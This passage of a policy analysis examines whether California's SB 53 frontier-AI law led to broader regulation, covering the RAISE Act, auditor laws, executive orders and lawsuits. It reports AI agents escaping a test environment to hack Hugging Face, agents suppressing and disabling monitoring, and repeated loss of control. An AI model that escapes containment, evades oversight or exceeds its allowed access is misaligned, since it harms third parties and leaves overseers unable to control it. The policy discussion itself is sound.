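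Some safety advocates did not think embarrassment would be enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that a developer could declare catastrophic risks unimportant and do essentially nothing about them. ARI expected that, without outside checks, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 "a step forward" but wanted stronger minimum standards and rigorous third-party evaluations.

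The bill's three sponsors, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, were more satisfied. Encode's Sunny Gandhi called the law a win for California and for the AI industry. In *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), Economic Security California Action's parent organization, Economic Security Project, put much of its emphasis on the planned public computing cluster.

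Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode who worked on SB 53, valued it partly as a signal. He told The New Republic, in *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, that no American jurisdiction had previously said so clearly that catastrophic risk from advanced AI was worth taking seriously. That signaling effect is close to Volokh's changed-attitudes path.

Anthropic went further and published a list of what should come next. In its endorsement of 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It argued that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back their safety programs. But it called SB 53 a foundation to build on, and made three suggestions:

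- The computing threshold was an acceptable start, but it might miss some powerful models.
- Developers should have to give more detail about their tests and precautions.
- Regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changes.

The last of these would give officials a power similar to one that the Assembly had removed from the bill three days earlier.

An opponent could take this list as proof of the slippery-slope claim. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, a more sympathetic online forum post, describes "starting small and working your way up" as a classic political strategy and asks whether these laws are meant as groundwork.

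Whether such a strategy confirms the claim depends on which version the opponent means. Under Volokh's definition, it doesn't matter that supporters announce their plans. Someone who dislikes the later steps still has a reason to resist the first one, and an announcement makes the later steps easier to predict. But if the complaint is that backers win support for a narrow law by hiding their wish for a broader one, Anthropic's list is evidence against it, because Anthropic stated its aims before the final votes, when legislators could still have rejected the bill over them. Legislatures also normally change laws this way, in public and one vote at a time.

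Anthropic's suggestions would extend SB 53's coverage and duties, but not to new subjects such as hiring software or companion chatbots. They therefore give little support to the fear that a law on catastrophic risk will turn into general AI regulation.

### The federal effort to override state laws

Companies that wanted one national standard had allies in Washington. Republicans in Congress first tried to add a 10-year ban on state AI regulation to a large budget bill in mid-2025. The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. Wiener added the safety rules to SB 53 after that vote, so they cannot have prompted the attempt.

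In September 2025, Albergotti reported that the White House saw SB 53 as another reason to block state AI laws. If Congress had responded to the bill by overriding those laws, the narrow law would have led to less state regulation.

Republicans next tried to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill, and failed again. President Trump then turned to an executive order. The New Republic reported that a draft called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and proposed cutting funds to states with laws like it. The order Trump signed in December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Wiener had already pointed out that a president cannot nullify a state law by executive order, so the administration would have to persuade judges. It is unclear whether anyone had challenged SB 53 itself in court by June 2026.

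In March 2026 the White House published a framework of "minimally burdensome" rules that it wanted Congress to adopt in place of state ones. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the plan by citing 1,200 state AI bills and "fifty states going in fifty different directions".

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) checked this claim against the laws states had passed. States enacted only 136 of the 1,136 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, and only 26 of those laws regulated AI companies directly. Of 276 laws enacted from 2023 to 2025, 33 contained specific rules for companies that develop or use AI, and those 33 came from just 12 states. These counts do not measure how heavy the burden is, since two conflicting laws may be harder for a developer to follow than ten similar ones. But Hayden also found that states had similar concerns,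 and suggested that Congress could use their laws as a template.

ARI argued against Congress making SB 53, a narrow law, the most that any state could require. It called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard and pointed to bills in Illinois and Michigan that would require the outside audits California had dropped.

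## Copies in other states and moves to strengthen the law in 2026

Congress did not preempt state AI laws, so other states could copy SB 53 or go further. New York and Illinois have both adopted similar frameworks inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, led by Scott Singer, on carrying out the law.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much stricter than SB 53. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, about a month before Wiener added safety rules to SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have prompted it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced much of its text with language from SB 53.

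| Provision | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
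| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| New oversight office | No | Yes | No |

The final RAISE Act matches SB 53 in coverage and goes slightly further in its duties. SB 53 seems to have made the act less strict, contrary to the slippery-slope claim. The evidence for this is fairly good because New York's legislators had already passed a stricter version. Hochul might have insisted on cuts anyway, but SB 53 gave her a model that another large state had accepted.

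The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services is some evidence for the claim that narrow AI safety laws lead to broad ones. It is closer than anything in SB 53 to the agency Dean Ball warned about, whose officials might gradually extend their reach. The RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so there is no record yet of how the office operates.

It is unclear whether SB 53 made Illinois's SB 315 lighter or stricter than it would otherwise have been. SB 53 may have been the model for it, but Illinois legislators also had a bill before them in 2025 that would have required the outside audits California had dropped.

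### The Hugging Face incident and the reporting gap

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. California later sued, alleging that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it.

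It looks like just the kind of event that SB 53's reporting rules were for. But in September the governor asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "recently reported incidents", which implies that the existing definition did not. Each of its four categories leaves the incident out, or arguably does:

- **Access to model weights.** A developer must report unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents broke into another company's systems, and the attack caused no known injuries.
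- **Catastrophic risk.** The known effects fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.
- **Loss of control.** This describes the incident well, but it too requires death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** No injury is necessary here. But the model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Breaking out of a test environment does not always involve deceiving anyone.

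The deception category leaves the most room for argument. Boone notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Whether that is reportable depends on how the agents did it and how much danger it revealed, which the developer is the first to judge.

The legislature created part of this gap with its September 2025 amendments, which made several kinds of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm. This compromise made SB 53 easier to pass, but it also gave people a reason to seek changes to the law within a year.

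### OpenAI's request

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, by covering models still in training. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only once a third party gets access to a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so the request addressed a weakness in the law.

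One reply is that the change would burden OpenAI's rivals. OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards after the attack, so new rules might be easier for it to meet than for a competitor starting from scratch. That is a good reason to check the details of any OpenAI proposal, but it does not show that the rule would be bad, and OpenAI would have to follow it too.

OpenAI's request would add duties for companies that SB 53 already covers. It fits part of Volokh's political-power path, in which a first law weakens the opposition to a second. A company that already writes safety frameworks and risk summaries has less to lose from stricter versions of them. But OpenAI made the request a month after its own models hacked another company, which is a simpler explanation for the timing.

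### Certified verifiers and registered auditors

Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that prepare for outside checks on AI companies. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state certify independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. Developers can choose whether to use these organizations. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

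Both legislators introduced their bills in February 2025, before SB 53 contained any safety rules and well before the Hugging Face incident, so neither event can explain why the bills existed. The incidents may have helped the bills pass, since Newsom wrote that he had acted "against the backdrop" of recent revelations about AI.

SB 813 adds voluntary oversight for developers. AB 1405 extends state rules to AI auditors. It also reaches slightly beyond catastrophic risk, because the auditors it covers assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and California has AI laws on many other subjects.

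These laws could make compulsory audits more likely. A legislature that wants to require audits must first decide who is qualified to do them, and California has started to settle that. This is Volokh's lower-costs path, although the first step here is SB 813 rather than SB 53. Auditing firms could also lobby for more work. In September, Governor Newsom signed both the voluntary scheme and *Executive Order N-9-26*, dated 18 September, which raised the possibility of compulsory checks.

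### The September executive order

The order set deadlines for the two new laws. California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for certifying verifiers by 1 May 2027 and do the groundwork for the auditor register by 1 December 2027. The agency also had until 16 November 2026 to advise on whether four changes to state law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- requiring large frontier developers to host independent verification organizations in their labs for periodic audits and evaluations
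- having independent verifiers check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies must produce
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier regularly confirming that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents.

None of this changed what SB 53 requires, because a governor cannot amend a statute by executive order. If the legislature adopted all four ideas, they would mainly add duties for developers that SB 53 already covers.

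SB 53 made two of the changes easier to propose. The law already requires companies to have safety documents, so it is simple to add a rule that verifiers must check them. Legislators can also widen the definition of an incident without building a reporting system. The ideas of onsite audits and a kill switch are older than SB 53. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order revived parts of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down.

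The order cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. It also cites calls from people in the AI industry, including company leaders, for slower development and stricter rules. The timing supports the idea that events changed Newsom's mind, since SB 53 had been in force since January and he ordered this review only after the incidents came to light.

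The incidents added to existing pressure for stricter rules. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office had already reviewed a proposed ballot initiative that would have addressed the oversight of certain frontier AI companies (*A.G. File No. 2025-034*, 2026).

### The November recommendations

The state released its recommendations on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Their proposals went well beyond the four ideas in the order.

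The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says that the state rather than the companies should set baseline safety standards. This would replace a central feature of SB 53, that each large developer writes its own framework. Independent organizations would test and verify companies' work throughout training, development and deployment.

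Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents and develop independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown, which goes further than SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but does not restrict what kinds of research they may do. A cap would have the same purpose of preventing catastrophes, but it would be a much larger intervention.

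It is less clear how far coverage would grow. The executive order's proposal for onsite audits applied to large frontier developers, but the announcement says the baseline standards should apply to "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would be a major expansion, since it would include a startup with no frontier model. However, the same announcement says the independent oversight is for "powerful AI models", so a bill might be much narrower than "all AI companies" suggests.

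If a bill did cover smaller companies, SB 53 might not be the cause, because Newsom had already objected to covering only the largest models when he vetoed SB 1047.

Ziosi and colleagues had published their report eight days earlier. They write that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In their view, SB 53 helps by producing evidence for later policy. They say the law "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen independent evaluation, make sure the government hears about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

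An opponent could fairly say that this makes SB 53 a first step by design, and Ziosi and colleagues do expect later laws to build on what it reveals. But evidence can also show that a rule is unnecessary or does not work, so a law that produces evidence need not lead to stricter ones. The report's advisers even included Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who has since joined OpenAI.

Newsom now wants Congress and the president to adopt California's approach or treat it as a minimum. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes him asking for "a floor, not a ceiling".

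### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November, two days before the recommendations came out, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His investigators had subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

The suit relies on two older, general laws. The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the civil code on public nuisances. That page does not cite SB 53, and Lecher's (2026) account of the suit, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, does not mention it either.

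SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because California courts let plaintiffs base an "unlawful" practice claim on a breach of another statute. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If those policies were part of its published framework, or its statements about safeguards concerned catastrophic risk, that conduct might also violate SB 53.

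Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the conduct and pay civil penalties. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, 400 times as much. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

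According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents. Under a wider reporting rule, the state might have received that information routinely. This is a practical argument for expanding SB 53 that does not depend on wanting to regulate AI more generally.

Four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the general business law. California could already take AI companies to court without a broad AI statute, and blocking SB 53 would not have prevented that.

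### Enacted and proposed changes

On 30 September, the governor's office also announced new AI rules to protect workers in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). This is the year's clearest example of AI rules expanding to a new subject, but there is little sign that SB 53 caused it. California was already passing laws on specific uses of AI before it had a frontier safety law.

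The table sorts the main steps by status, type of growth and most likely cause.

| Step | Status in early December 2026 | Type of growth | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted | Coverage, by extending similar rules to another state | Neither SB 53 nor the incidents, though SB 53 shaped the lighter final text |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Coverage, by extending similar rules to another state | SB 53, at least in part |
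| SB 813 on verifiers | Enacted | Duties, but voluntary for developers | Neither at first; the incidents may have helped it pass |
| AB 1405 on auditors | Enacted | Coverage, with some new subject matter | Neither at first; the incidents may have helped it pass |
| AI worker protections | Enacted | Subject matter | Probably neither |
| OpenAI's request | Proposed | Duties | The incidents |
| Changes considered in the executive order | Proposed | Duties | The incidents, with SB 53 as a base |
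| November recommendations | Proposed | Duties, and possibly coverage | The incidents, with SB 53 as a base |
| Bonta's lawsuit | Pending in court | None, because it uses existing law | The incidents |

As of early December 2026, none of the recommended changes to SB 53 had become law. Newsom leaves office in January, so the changes now depend on the legislature and his successor, Xavier Becerra. Newsroom America reported that Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office.
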